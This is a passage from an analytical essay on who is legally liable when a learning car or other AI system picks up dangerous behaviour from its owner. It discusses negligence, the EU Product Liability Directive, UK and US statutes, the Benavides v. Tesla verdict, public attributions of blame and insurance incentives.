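If she can obtain the car's log, she can show that the learned gap made the difference. But this doesn't settle who should pay. Porter and colleagues recommend a test of causation under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The owner's driving, the maker's learning rule and the other driver's swerve could all meet that test.

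The injured person has to show that the owner was careless. With cruise control this may be easy, because the owner is still the driver and a careful driver doesn't follow 0.8 seconds behind another car, so it hardly matters where the cruise control got the habit. In a fully self-driving car the owner might only be a passenger, so the injured person would have to show that he was careless months earlier, when he taught the car. He could reply that the maker had invited him to drive normally and promised to filter out anything dangerous.

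To prove that the maker was at fault, the claimant has to show that a reasonable company would have set a longer minimum gap or tested the system with aggressive drivers. The best evidence would be the company's own records. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes that designers document what a learning system optimises and update the document as its behaviour changes. Such reports would make harms more foreseeable and help courts divide liability between designers and fleet managers. They would also give claimants evidence, so a company might prefer not to write them unless the law required it.

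Under strict liability, she no longer has to prove that anyone was careless, but in most product liability law she still has to prove that the car was defective. American courts usually judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, so many of the same arguments about the minimum gap would come up again. A purer form would require her to prove only that the system caused her injury. That would be simplest for her, but the maker might have to pay even when a careful human driver would have hit her too.

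### The European product liability directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to prove a defect and a causal link, but not fault, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. The directive protects any individual who suffers the kinds of damage it covers, so a pedestrian injured by a car doesn't need to have bought or used it.

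A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, continued learning after sale is a factor in that judgment. According to Recital 32, which explains this rule, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is close to a direct answer to Matthias, since the manufacturer can't escape liability merely because it didn't expect the machine's behaviour.

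But the directive doesn't make every learned harm a defect. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) reports two proposed tests. The first is whether the learning product is substantially safer than a human doing the same task. The second is whether the manufacturer could have avoided the behaviour with a reasonable alternative. The pedestrian might lose under the first test if learning cars are safer than human drivers on average, but win under the second because a longer minimum gap was available.

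#### Defects that appear later

Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. That defence would defeat most claims about taught conduct, because the learning happens after sale. Article 11 removes it when the defect comes from any of the following within the manufacturer's control: software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* notes that the extended liability can include defects that arise through machine learning.

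Izquierdo Grau also treats control as the crucial condition. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, which covers most connected cars. A car that learns from its owner but can't receive updates is a harder case. The pedestrian could argue that the learning rule was defective from the start because it set no adequate minimum gap, and that the owner's driving only exposed the defect.

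Another defence comes closer to the gap Matthias described. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was in its control. Countries may disallow this defence in some circumstances. Where it applies, courts will have to reconcile it with Recital 32. A manufacturer will struggle to use it for following distance, because the danger of driving too close is well known.

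#### Modifications and the ten-year limit

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market legally becomes its manufacturer. A business that removed the minimum gap from used cars and resold them could therefore be liable for harm caused by what the cars learned next. An owner who lets his own car learn as designed would not become its manufacturer.

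Learning can count as a substantial modification of a product, which restarts the period after which claims expire. That period is normally ten years from when the product reached the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the change must raise the risk or alter the hazard, and the manufacturer's original risk assessment must not have foreseen it. A company that foresaw its cars learning short gaps might therefore be free of liability sooner than one that did not.

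Izquierdo Grau thinks the ten-year limit is a poor fit for products that learn, because a car may learn dangerous behavior in its eleventh year. He proposes starting the period when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. The European Law Institute, a legal research body, had suggested a different exception for machine learning, but legislators did not adopt it. Izquierdo Grau's proposal would protect people from old cars, but a company that can always send updates might never lose control, so its liability might never end. The proposal could also give companies a reason to stop safety updates so that the period starts. He acknowledges that a fixed limit helps manufacturers insure themselves and that many products become obsolete within ten years.

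#### What the directive leaves out

Izquierdo Grau would apply the rule on continued learning only to generative AI, which he contrasts with systems that don't change after sale. But whether a system is generative is a separate question from whether it changes after sale. Kia's cruise control learns on the road but generates no text or images, and a generative model's weights can stay fixed between releases. Article 7 refers to the ability to learn, so there is little reason to exclude the cruise control.

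He also doubts how far the directive covers chatbots used as an online service. The directive counts software and AI systems as products but doesn't count information as one, so a court might treat harmful advice as information rather than a product defect. The chatbot lawsuits discussed earlier are American and don't depend on this rule, but a similar case in Europe might.

The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some data. It doesn't by itself cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a builder whose name a search engine links with fraud, or borrowers who pay more for their loans. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could rule out claims against the volunteers behind an agent program.

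Article 13 may be the most valuable provision for the pedestrian. If a defect and another person's conduct together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same. Kia could not reduce her compensation by showing that the owner had taught the car to drive badly, though it could try to recover some of the money from him. If the manufacturer disobeys a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume a defect.

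#### Progress in national law

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June 2026, though ten other countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published draft bills. Countries generally cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient, but Jones Day found significant differences between the drafts.

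Delay matters because a directive doesn't directly bind private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, the pedestrian could ask a court to read existing law in line with the directive, but she could not rely on the directive alone against a carmaker. The 1985 rules will still cover products that reached the market before the deadline, though according to Jones Day a substantial modification or update may bring such a product under the new rules.

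### Britain, California and Rhode Island

For self-driving vehicles, Britain has separated compensating the victim from deciding who was to blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian would not have to find out whether the car's behaviour came from its design or from its owner.

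The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on that system. It requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving vehicle behaves, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences committed while the vehicle is driving itself. These vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A car that had learned from a careless owner could fail that standard, and the company would be responsible. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Neither Act's special rules would cover Kia's cruise control, because the driver has to keep watching the road.

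California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. A carmaker couldn't argue that the car alone was responsible, for example, but it could still argue that the owner had taught the car to follow too closely. The owner, who used and perhaps modified the AI, couldn't blame the car's autonomy either.

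Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, would have gone further. Broadly, it would have made developers of certain AI models strictly liable to non-users if the model did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. It was meant for cases where the user neither intended nor foresaw the harm. The bill's approach would solve the problem with the comparison to employers, because a court could judge the machine's act by human standards without treating the machine as a person. The bill did not become law in the 2025 session.

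S 358 would have worked well for accidental teaching. If an assistant had gradually learned from its owner to send threatening messages, and the owner hadn't foreseen this, the recipient could have sued the developer. Cases in which the owner half knew what he was encouraging would have been harder. The developer would have had a strong incentive to prove that the owner had foreseen the harm, and the owner might have had much less money than the developer to pay damages.

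### How one jury divided the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what happens when a driver and a manufacturer both contribute to a bystander's death. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

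Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had given them too much confidence in it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal.

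Autopilot had not learned from McGee, so the jury didn't have to decide who was responsible for taught conduct. With a car that learns from its owner, the owner could be at fault for what he had taught it earlier as well as for not watching the road. The maker could be at fault for the learning rule as well as for letting the owner stop paying attention. Jurors would have to assign a percentage of fault to each of these without any agreed way to measure them.

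How a jury divides fault matters less to the victim than the rule for who covers a share that a defendant doesn't pay. Suppose the jury in the pedestrian's case finds the driver 60% at fault and the maker 40%. Her losses are $300,000, and the owner has $50,000 of insurance and no other money.

| Rule | Maker's final cost | From owner's insurance | Pedestrian receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner is liable | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
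| Each pays only their own share | $120,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| Maker pays in full, then recovers what it can | $250,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share. The European directive is closer to the last row, provided that the car was defective. The rule in that row guarantees the pedestrian's compensation but makes the company pay for some of the owner's fault. This is easier to justify for taught conduct than for a driver's texting, because the maker decided that the owner's driving should shape how the car drives.

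### Whom people blame

Research suggests that the public doesn't share Matthias's view that there may be nobody to blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reviews findings that people assign some responsibility to autonomous systems, though less than to humans.

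Assigning responsibility to the machine doesn't help the victim, because a machine has no money and courts can't order it to pay. If jurors privately gave a car 20% of the blame, they might award 20% less against the people who made and taught it. California's law would prevent a defendant from arguing for that reduction, but it can't control how jurors privately assign blame.

Custers and colleagues warn of a different error, blaming the person nearest to the machine just for being nearest. A driver is visible at the scene, while the engineers who chose the minimum gap are not. The Benavides jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver, but he had stopped watching the road, so the verdict isn't evidence of this error.

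None of these findings shows how people divide blame between someone who taught a system and the company that allowed the teaching. Researchers could test this by describing the same crash to three groups. One group would read that the car's following distance was a factory setting, another that the owner selected it, and the third that the car learned it from the owner. If the owner's share of the blame rose only when he selected the distance, people would be treating teaching more like an accident than a choice.

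### What insurance changes

Most injured pedestrians deal with an insurer, whoever was at fault. Insurance compensates victims up to the policy's limit when the owner can't pay, but it can also remove his reason to be careful. In the earlier model, a selfish owner who expects to pay a share of other people's losses behaves like one who cares about those losses to the same degree. If his premium stays the same however his car behaves, his share is close to zero, and he has no more reason to be careful than if he were not liable.

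An insurer could restore the incentive by charging more for cars that have learned to leave shorter gaps. Owners would then pay for part of the risk to pedestrians, even if they didn't understand it. The insurer would need regular data on how the car drives, which also reveals where its owner goes. It might get most of the benefit if the car sent only a single figure calculated on board, such as its average following distance.

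Manufacturers' insurers can compare claims across a company's entire fleet and demand a longer minimum gap before renewing its cover, but only if claims reach the manufacturer. If drivers' insurers routinely pay and never try to recover the money, the manufacturer's premium won't reflect what its cars learned. The British system also depends on insurers recovering money from manufacturers, because the motor insurer pays first and then has to decide whether a claim against the manufacturer is worth the cost. It may well decide not to pursue a claim for a $20,000 injury if that involves a dispute over what the car had learned.
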